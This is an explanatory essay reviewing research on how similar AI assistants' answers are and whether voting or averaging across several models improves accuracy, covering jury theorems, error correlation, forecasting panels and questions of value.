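The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering.

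In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, two groups stood out, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. They concluded that combining several models may not produce real diversity when the models have similar training.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, and they describe it as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request, including two written by people, will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and so score far higher.

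For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the original answers to each request by their main idea, once with a clustering program and once by having Claude Fable 5 read them. Then they measured the similarity of answers that had different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

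Some of the effect remains after this test, as the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. However, the original pairs in this calculation came from the same model, so they are better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models are alike. Different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas. By this rough comparison, the least similar models are about as far apart as two different ideas, and the most similar are clearly closer.

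The finding that answers concentrate on a single idea also holds up. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. In a set of older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figure was 90.2%. They dispute that the answers form two groups, because weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older answers and was one of many rare ideas. They tried 12 topics, and time drew some of the least varied answers.

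Neither team knows how often people would choose the river. It is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The researchers also found that changing the request can make the answers more varied. For example, they told the models to work out which metaphor most models would produce and then avoid it. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise reliably, and they did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

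### How much variety a second model adds

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) included human answers, which the earlier studies lacked. They took 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, keeping only requests that at least three people had answered. They collected 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models and measured similarity with the same embedding program as Jiang and colleagues.

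| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two from the same model | 0.857 |
| Two from different models | 0.750 |
| Two from different people | 0.657 |

Asking the same model again gives much less variety than asking another person, with a difference of 0.200. Switching to a different model makes up 0.107 of that, or slightly more than half. Switching increased variety on all 390 requests, so a panel gives more variety than asking one assistant repeatedly. But two models still resemble each other more than two people do.

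"Half" is only a rough estimate. The human figure rests on about three answers per request, and the model answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues found that cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the amount of repetition within a model, but they did not repeat this check across different models. They also measured the similarity between models with only one embedding program, and another might give different gaps between the three figures. Closing half the gap in similarity also does not necessarily mean supplying half of the missing ideas.

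The choice of models probably makes switching look more useful than it is. The smallest ones sometimes produced nonsense in languages other than English, which is very unlike a normal answer. Only eight of the 253 possible pairs of models were less alike than two people, and all eight included one of two very small models with this problem. The study did not include commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the figure for a typical panel could be higher or lower.

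Different models' answers were more alike than human answers in 12 of the 13 languages, with Basque the exception. Generally, the better a model could translate into a language, the more repetitive its answers in that language were. Davey and colleagues don't claim that translation skill causes repetition, but the pattern gives little reason to expect better models to give more varied answers.

### How many different claims the models make

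Two texts can have a similar style but contain different facts, so comparing whole texts may miss what matters most to someone looking for information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims instead. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and important people and events in 12 countries. For each topic they used 200 different requests, such as one for an essay. A model then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning.

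A simple count of the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues therefore used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to describe how varied the species in a habitat are. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different claims, the formula is:

D = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Suppose a model's answers about the Berlin Wall contain only four different claims. If each makes up a quarter of the total, D is 4. If one makes up 70% and the other three 10% each, D is about 2.6, so the answers are as varied as if they contained 2.6 equally common claims. A model with twice the D of another has twice the effective number of claims, which makes scores easy to compare between models.

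By this measure, models became more diverse between late 2022 and 2025 in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 was the most diverse, with an average of 2,621. But the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% more, and Wright and colleagues consider that a low estimate for web search. Someone who read those pages would see a wider range of claims than someone who asked GPT-5 about the same topic in 200 different ways. Few people would do either, so the comparison shows what each source can supply rather than what a typical user sees.

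Giving the models search results made their answers more diverse, adding about 657 to a diversity score that averaged 940 without search. The increase was larger for topics about the United States than for those about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran the searches from the US.

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Another possible reason is that small models make more things up. The diversity measure does not check whether a claim is true, so an invented detail raises the score as much as a neglected fact does. A high score also does not show that an answer covers the views people hold.

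Wright and colleagues also tested whose knowledge the answers contained by comparing the models' claims for eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers matched the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local ones better for none. The requests were in English, so a user who asked in the local language might get a different result. For someone who consults a panel in English, this gap in local-language material is harder to fix than an ordinary omission, because if all the assistants rely on English-language writing about Ethiopia or Brazil, asking more of them will mostly produce more of the same material.

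Wright and colleagues measured the variety within each model and didn't test how far the claims of different models overlap. Two models with the same variety score could make entirely different claims or exactly the same ones. The rise in variety since 2022 benefits people who use one assistant, but it doesn't show that a second assistant now adds more than it used to.

### Why separate companies build similar assistants

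The most obvious cause is that companies train their models on much of the same text. Anyone who copies the public web will collect the same encyclopedia articles, popular misconceptions and clichés about time. This explanation fits the models' preference for English accounts over local ones. It also fits the finding that models with the same basic design agree more often when they are wrong, although the design itself could also have an effect. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't measure the overlap directly.

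A second likely cause is that models learn from other models. Developers use existing models to write training examples, and later models also train on the large amount of machine-written text now on the web. *Culture in the Code* (2026) cites the writer Jathan Sadowski's term for the result, "Habsburg AI", after the inbred royal family. It also describes experiments in which repeated training on generated text caused "model collapse", a gradual loss of variety. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), rare material disappears in this process.

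Those experiments show the possible effects of repeated training, but not whether commercial assistants have suffered them. Wright and colleagues found that claims have become more diverse, which is evidence against a general collapse so far. But models can grow more alike without collapsing. If several companies train on text written by ChatGPT, their assistants may all pick up its phrases and mistakes. Jiang and colleagues mention such contamination and shared data as possible reasons why Chinese and American models resemble each other, but say they can't confirm either.

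Companies also use similar methods to teach models which answers people prefer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that models trained this way show less variety in their concepts than the versions they started from, and far less than people do. A study by Jiang and colleagues suggests how this might happen. Twenty-five people rated each answer in a set, and they often disagreed about which was better. The models that companies use to score answers during training matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed. These scoring models gave different scores to answers that people liked equally on average, so training with them could favour one kind of answer where several would do. This would make assistants from different companies alike only if their scoring models favoured the same kind.

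However, one experiment makes it less likely that preference training on its own produces the strongly correlated errors of GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues gave three small open-weight models extra training of a similar kind, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was far lighter than what large companies do, so it may have been too weak to show an effect.

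Assistants may make similar errors partly because they have improved. As models get better, they stop making the easy mistakes on which they used to differ, and the questions they still get wrong are more often ones that all of them get wrong. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open-weight ones. Adding weaker models to a panel can therefore make its errors more varied, but it also increases their number.

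These causes can coexist with the political differences between assistants. Shared text and borrowed answers affect almost everything a model writes, but a company that wants a particular position on Taiwan or transgender rights can train for it late in development, on those subjects alone. Assistants may therefore differ most on the subjects that their makers or governments care about, and least on questions that nobody has given special attention.

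## Voting and averaging when there is a right answer

A vote improves accuracy when more voters are right than wrong, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. How much a panel gains from voting depends on how often its members are wrong on the same questions. Mathematicians began with the easy case, in which members' errors coincide only by chance.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

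In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority vote of a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

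If nine voters are each right 68% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right about 87% of the time. This is the chance that at least five of them are right. The chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.68⁵ × 0.32⁴, or about 19%, where 126 is the number of ways to pick five voters out of nine. The chances of six, seven, eight and nine right answers make up the rest. With three such voters, the majority would be right about 76% of the time.

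The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each of the nine voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 38% of the time. A panel therefore needs members that do better than a coin toss on the question at hand. High average accuracy across many subjects doesn't guarantee this, because a popular misconception can mislead most of the members at once.

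*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem for committees of language models on tasks with distinct, easily compared outputs, such as yes and no. Assistants usually write paragraphs, so a voting tool must first group the paragraphs that give the same answer.

### Averaging estimates

When a panel averages its estimates, an exact identity applies. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take it from a 1994 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby:

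squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the assistants' estimates and their average. Suppose 10,000 people attended a protest, and three assistants estimate 5,000, 8,000 and 14,000. Their average is 9,000. In thousands, the squared errors are 25, 4 and 16, which average 15. The squared distances from the average are 16, 1 and 25, which average 14. The squared error of the average is therefore 15 − 14 = 1, which is smaller than the best assistant's 4.

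The identity doesn't require independence, and the spread can't be negative, so an average always does at least as well as its typical member, though it may do worse than the best one. If the assistants estimate 12,000, 15,000 and 18,000, the average has a squared error of 31 − 6 = 25, while the best assistant's is 4. All three estimates are too high, and averaging can't remove an error they share.

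An early test with language models showed such a shared error. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question they took the median forecast and calculated its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

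The crowd of models scored 0.20 and a crowd of 925 people scored 0.19, a difference far too small to matter with 31 questions. But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. The twelve models' individual scores average about 0.23, so the crowd beat its typical member, as expected from the identity, but probably not its best. The models' forecasts also leaned towards yes, averaging 57% although only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) ended in a yes.

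*The Oracle's Fingerprint* later found the same lean on 568 questions. GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a yes by 12 percentage points on average, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging the three would leave an overestimate of 11 points. These are older models, and newer ones may lean less or in another direction, but someone would still have to measure the lean on past questions and correct for it, because the forecasts alone don't show it.

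Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried a correction of this kind. Fifteen models estimated probabilities for 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven trained simple programs on 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each model, then tested them on 94 questions decided after every model's training data ended. The trained programs were more accurate than any single model and than ordinary averages. The people trading on Manifold were still substantially more accurate than the models.

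The test also showed that research on past events can greatly overstate how well a panel will predict future ones. Large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones across the original questions, but 8.9% better on questions that no model's training data could have covered. The large models' training data probably included many of the original outcomes.

Averaging more forecasts brings quickly diminishing returns. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that scores improved sharply as the number of averaged forecasts rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to 15. Adding a different kind of forecaster can help more. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the median human forecast and let it revise its own, which improved its score from 0.17 to 0.14. Simply averaging GPT-4's forecast with the human one made better use of the human information, giving a score of 0.13.

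### The effective number of votes

Condorcet's second condition, independence, is the one that panels of assistants clearly fail. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives a way to express how badly:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average pairwise correlation between their errors. The effective number of votes, n_eff, is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as the panel. Nine voters count as nine if φ is 0, but as only one if φ is 1, because they then always err together. For any φ above 0, n_eff cannot exceed 1/φ, however many voters join.

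Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each model judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" doesn't strictly imply "a man is giving a concert", though some readers would say it does. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

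On 1,000 of these pairs, φ was 0.391. The nine models therefore provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Kohli repeated the test with two other sets of sentences and with RewardBench, in which models pick the better of two answers to a request.

| Task | Possible answers | Effective votes | Vote of all nine | Best single model |
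|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 3 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 3 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation | 2 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better answer (RewardBench) | 2 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first set, the models were right about 68% of the time on average, like the nine voters in the example above. Kohli's simulation of independent voting predicted that the panel would be right 94% of the time. This is higher than the 87% in the example because there are three labels, so the wrong votes can split between two labels. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, 22 points below the simulation.

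All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The reported figures also imply that all nine chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51. If each had picked one of the two wrong labels at random, all nine would have agreed less than one time in 200.

Agreement among the nine models in Kohli's study still predicted accuracy. They were right 90.9% of the time when unanimous, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. This gives some support to Perplexity's advice to dig deeper when models disagree. But Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts from independent voters would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, while the models' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. A user who treats nine matching answers as almost certainly right will be wrong far more often than they expect.

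An answer counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the most common label given by a hundred people, and the sentences are often ambiguous. If the labels split 45 to 40 to 15, an "error" may be a sensible reading. But when Kohli checked the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench has fixed answers, and its result was the lowest of the four.

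Question difficulty may also explain part of the 22-point gap. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap. The true share may be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find difficult. A larger share would change the explanation for the panel's shortfall, but not its accuracy of 72.0%.

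Consumer tools usually query three or four assistants. With Kohli's φ, three assistants would give about 1.7 effective votes and four about 1.8. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, whose forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77, would count as only 1.2 independent forecasters.

### When wrong answers scatter

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports a much better result for panels, mainly in mathematics. Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. The usual method, self-consistency, takes the final answer that appears most often in the twelve. In Liu's alternative, four models from different companies (Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) each solve the problem once, without seeing the others' work. The method then selects the one of the twelve solutions whose answer has the most support among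 the four models.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school pupils, self-consistency picked a right answer for 11 of the 30 problems (36.7%) and the panel for 17 (56.7%). The panel couldn't have done better, because Qwen's twelve solutions to each of the other 13 problems were all wrong. Liu repeated the comparison with DeepSeek writing the solutions and again found a gain of 20 percentage points.

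The gains were smaller elsewhere, at 7.2 points on a large set of olympiad problems, 2.4 on general knowledge and half a point on school arithmetic, where Qwen was already right 96.7% of the time. On graduate-level science, the gain of 2.6 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

On the AIME, the four models reached 70.0% by voting on their own answers, with one solution each. Self-consistency with 32 solutions from Qwen reached 43.3%. A model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again, so its mistake often becomes the majority answer when it is sampled repeatedly.

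The errors of Liu's models were more correlated on average than those of Kohli's (0.47 against 0.391), though one might expect the reverse. The correlation measures whether two models were both wrong, but not whether they gave the same wrong answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so four models can all get a problem wrong and give four different numbers. If only two of the four are right, their answer still wins the vote when the other two give different wrong answers.

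Liu therefore adds a third quantity to average accuracy (a) and error correlation (ρ). This is s, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. For three models, the chance that all agree on the same wrong answer is:

P = s³ × (b/k) × ((b + 1)/(k + 1)) × ((b + 2)/(k + 2)), where k = 1/ρ − 1 and b = (1 − a)k

Suppose each model is right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Then k is 1.5 and b is 0.45, and the three fractions are 0.30, 0.58 and 0.70. These are the chances that the first model is wrong, that the second is wrong if the first is, and that the third is wrong if the first two are. Multiplying them gives a 12.2% chance that all three are wrong.

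If s is 0.5, the models all give the shared wrong answer in an eighth of those cases, so the chance of a unanimous mistake is about 1.5%. If s is 1, it is the full 12%. In this example, all three models are right at once about half the time, so a unanimous answer would be wrong about 3% of the time when s is 0.5 and almost 20% when s is 1, although the models are equally accurate in both cases.

Liu's measurements show the same contrast. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. All four gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of all MMLU-Pro questions. The olympiad problems are a partial exception among the mathematics tests, because all four models gave the same wrong answer to 4.0% of them.

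The science test had six such mistakes in 198 questions. Liu found that in two of them the models were right but had written the answer in an unexpected format. In each of the other four, the models had made the same assumption. On one question, for example, the models all gave the heat released in forming a compound per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram.

Much of the disagreement between Liu and Kohli comes from the kind of answers their tasks allowed. Kohli's models had only two or three labels to choose from, so they could hardly avoid making the same mistakes. The results also differ because Liu compared the panel mainly with one model sampled repeatedly, while Kohli compared it with its best member. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest model when the members differ greatly in strength, and on the AIME, dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek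 raised the panel's accuracy from 70% to 77%.

### Choosing the members

A user who knew which assistant was best on a subject could often just ask that one. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models on medical questions was right 88.0% of the time and cost 10.2 times as much as the best model alone, which was right 88.3% of the time. The best group of four reached 89.4%, but the researchers could identify it only by scoring every combination against the answer key. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) found that votes across models mostly scored between their worst and best members.

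Users rarely know which assistant is best for their question. Taking a vote reduces the risk of relying on a poor one, and the more useful question is which models to include.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors are independent, one should use the most accurate models available. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can improve the combined answer more than a stronger one. For an average of two estimates with no consistent bias, the expected squared error is (e₁² + e₂² + 2r·e₁·e₂)/4, where e₁ and e₂ are the typical errors and r is the correlation between them.

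Suppose an assistant's typical error is 10, so its squared error is 100. Averaging its answers with those of an equally good assistant reduces the squared error only to 95 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with those of a less accurate assistant, with a typical error of 12, reduces it to 79 if the correlation is 0.3.

Aitchison and colleagues found a real case of this in forecasting. They had five models answer 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

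Grok was only third in accuracy, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best remaining team scored about 1.7 points lower on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

This is encouraging for varied panels, but luck probably exaggerates the gains, because the researchers chose and scored the best team on the same 113 questions. They treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact differences. All five models also had similar accuracy. A much weaker model could do more harm than good, especially in a vote, where a few weak members can outvote a strong one.

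Models from different countries can still make the same mistakes. The three most correlated pairs of models in Kohli's panel each came from different companies, and one pair was France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Removing either model increased the effective number of votes. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, that number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same test items. DeepSeek may give a panel a different view of Tibet but add almost nothing to its reading of an ambiguous sentence.

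Turkmen and colleagues also show that selection has limits. They assume that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, affects all the models' errors. If each model is right 70% of the time and this factor gives the hidden scores behind their errors a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of models, combined in the best possible way, would be wrong about 20% of the time.

### Other ways to count the votes

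A panel can also keep the same members but count their votes differently, most simply by giving more weight to accurate models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that for independent voters and two options, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the voter's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so it would take six of the weaker models to outvote the stronger one.

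Weighting the models can't do much about mistakes they share. When Kohli weighted the nine models by accuracy, the panel improved from 72.0% to 72.2% on the first set of sentences. An older method, which estimates each voter's typical mistakes without an answer key, lowered the result to 70.7%. Across all four tasks, the consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

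A more ambitious idea is to look for cases where the majority is wrong. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule for this in 2017. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average the group predicted that 75% would. "No" wins because it got 40% of the vote, more than the predicted 25%, and it is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works here because people who know the truth often also know that the mistake is common, while people who make the mistake don't expect much disagreement.

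Ai and colleagues adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models. They estimated the expected votes from many earlier answers, by calculating how often one model chooses an option when another does, instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with four voters of different accuracy and two options, the rule was right 79.9% of the time, and a plain majority vote was right 85.1% of the time. They also proved that, under their assumptions, the rule does worse on average than a majority vote.

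Their explanation is that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people. However, the main proof assumes that the models err independently once the right answer is fixed. This excludes the shared misconceptions that the rule is meant to correct. A fairer test would ask each assistant to predict the others' answers and use questions known to mislead most of them.

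Ai and colleagues also tried an inverse version of the rule. For each option, it calculates the expected support if the other models had given different answers, then picks the option whose actual support exceeds that amount by the most. With four models on three real datasets, it beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

They then tested the methods on only the questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on 17.2% of these and the inverse rule on 18.7%. Their best method, which estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weights the votes accordingly, was still right on only 24.8%.

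### What contested facts have in common with these tests

People often ask an assistant whether a contested claim is true or false, for example that a virus escaped from a laboratory or that a policy raised unemployment. Such a claim has only one wrong verdict, so all the assistants that get it wrong give the same answer. In Liu's terms, s is 1 whatever the subject. When s was 1, the example panel made a unanimous mistake 12% of the time instead of 1.5%.

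Wrong answers can differ from one another more when a question asks for a number, a name or a date than when it asks for a yes or no. This is why a consensus rule like OneAnswerAI's can catch invented dates and citations. A panel is therefore more useful for asking "How many jobs did the policy eliminate?" than for asking whether it eliminated jobs, provided that the assistants aren't all repeating one widely quoted estimate.

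Direct tests of voting on public claims are scarce. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) comes close with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Three small open-weight models voted on 200 of the questions. The majority was right 42.3% of the time, compared with 45.1% for the best model and 35.2% for one picked at random. On questions that offered both a tempting falsehood and an option such as "I don't know", the majority chose the falsehood 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best model.

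This is expected where models share misconceptions, but it is weak evidence because the gap between the vote and the best model is about six questions. Kallem also describes drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817, and doesn't explain the difference.

Current assistants seem to do better on false claims that fact-checkers have already examined. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), three models, including GPT-5, each labelled most of ten recent false scientific claims as incorrect. A vote would presumably have done well too, but mainly because one assistant would have been enough. But *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which covers a wider range of claims, reports that models' fact-checking performance varies significantly by topic and language, and that models often refuse to classify a claim or get it wrong.

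For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact checked several leading chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, some on contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error that a vote could easily confirm.

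Full Fact didn't test a vote, but assistants tend to share these mistakes. If a government changed a benefit last month, every assistant that relies on older text will give the same outdated figure. If most of a panel say England's rules apply to the whole UK, a vote will give a reader in Scotland the wrong answer. A single assistant that looks up the current official page would be more useful than several that answer from memory.

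Open disputes are harder still, because nobody can measure a panel's accuracy on them. Liu's formula needs the models' accuracy, the correlation of their errors and their tendency to share wrong answers. Estimating these requires a few hundred questions with known answers, which researchers can take from disputes that investigators have settled. But once a dispute is settled, most of what people write about it gives the right answer, and assistants learn from that writing. A panel will therefore probably look more reliable on settled disputes than it is on open ones.

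## Why a vote does not settle a question of value

Once investigators settle a factual dispute, researchers can check a panel's votes against the answer, but no discovery will let them check its votes on whether it is wrong to eat meat.

Condorcet's jury theorem requires that the question have a right answer, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls its "central philosophical commitment". Without a right answer, a larger panel still gives a steadier result, but that result is only the answer most models give. Suppose 70% of all available models would answer that eating meat is wrong. A majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would give that answer about 78% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 101 almost always would.

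Elections have no answer key either, yet most people accept a majority as a fair way to decide them, partly because the voters have to live with the result and each has an equal claim to a say. Kenneth May made this idea precise in 1952. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, he proved that only majority rule meets four conditions for a choice between two options. It accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds to voters who change sides, so that one switch is enough to break a tie.

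Unlike citizens, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no moral claim to a say in whether a country should permit assisted dying, so treating them equally is a design decision rather than a moral requirement. A majority of assistants also doesn't show which side has the better reasons. A vote would favor three assistants that repeat one weak argument over a fourth that gives a strong argument against it.

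A majority of assistants can also differ from a majority of people. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled several models' judgments of personal conflicts that people described on Reddit. In one conflict, a man planned to pay for dinner on a date, but offered to pay only for his own meal after the woman indicated that she saw him as a friend. The models' pooled judgment was that his behaviour was immoral, but both groups of human annotators, ten Asian and ten European, found it acceptable.

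Across 400 conflicts, the models' pooled verdict matched people's judgments 56% of the time when the test was moral rules, and 61% when it was the greatest total benefit. A coin toss would match 50% of the time. The figures rose to 68% and 78% for the cases people found clearest. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, are old, and newer ones may do better, but even a panel that matched people perfectly would only show what people think.

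### If moral questions have true answers

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that the jury theorem does apply to moral questions. If it is a fact that slavery is wrong, as it is a fact that the Earth is round, then it is evidence for that fact when many competent people independently conclude that slavery is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that non-realists can argue this way too. If moral facts depend on what a society has worked out together, a vote can still be evidence of what they are, provided that they existed before the vote.

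This is a serious argument, and it would be a reason to listen to unanimous assistants if they were competent and independent. Competence is hard to establish. The assistants could pass a test of easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, and still each be wrong more often than right about euthanasia, in which case a majority vote would be less reliable than a single assistant. Independence is even less plausible here than for questions of fact, since companies also want to avoid giving offence and may train their assistants to express the same moral view, whether or not it is true.

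Models' moral answers also may not express stable judgments. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was worse, such as a harmful act or a disloyal one. They collected 12 sets of choices from each model, using six levels of severity and presenting every pair in both orders. A single ranking could explain the choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only eight if the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Changing which wrong came first changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

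When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same moral hierarchy, with one kind of harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that four companies' models had independently reached the same moral view.

The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and used the probabilities of the first token, so assistants that reason before answering may be more consistent. People's moral choices can also change with the order of the options. For now, though, a realist has reason to treat agreement among assistants as weak evidence and to pay more attention to their arguments than to their votes.

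### Averaging keeps a shared lean

Many users don't expect a panel to discover moral truths and only want the assistants' slants to cancel out. Averaging can do this only if the slants point in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher scores five assistants' answers about taxes and immigration on a left–right scale, where 0 is the midpoint of a country's voters and negative numbers are to the left. The scores are −12, −10, −8, −5 and +3:

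(−12 − 10 − 8 − 5 + 3) / 5 = −32 / 5 = −6.4

The average is less extreme than the scores of three of the five assistants, but it is still well to the left of the voters. Each score is the sum of the shared lean, −6.4, and the assistant's own deviation from it (−5.6, −3.6, −1.6, +1.4 and +9.4). The deviations add up to zero, so averaging removes them and leaves the lean. For the panel to average 0, the fifth assistant would have to score +35 instead of +3. The median, which people often use to limit the influence of extreme members, is even further to the left, at −8.

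Opposite slants can be hard to find among models, because even the rightmost of several can be left of centre. To grade political answers fairly, *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three judges from across the range it had observed: GPT-4.1 mini as the leftmost, Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle and Grok 4.1 as the rightmost. The judges agreed closely with one another, and they still strongly penalised right-leaning answers.

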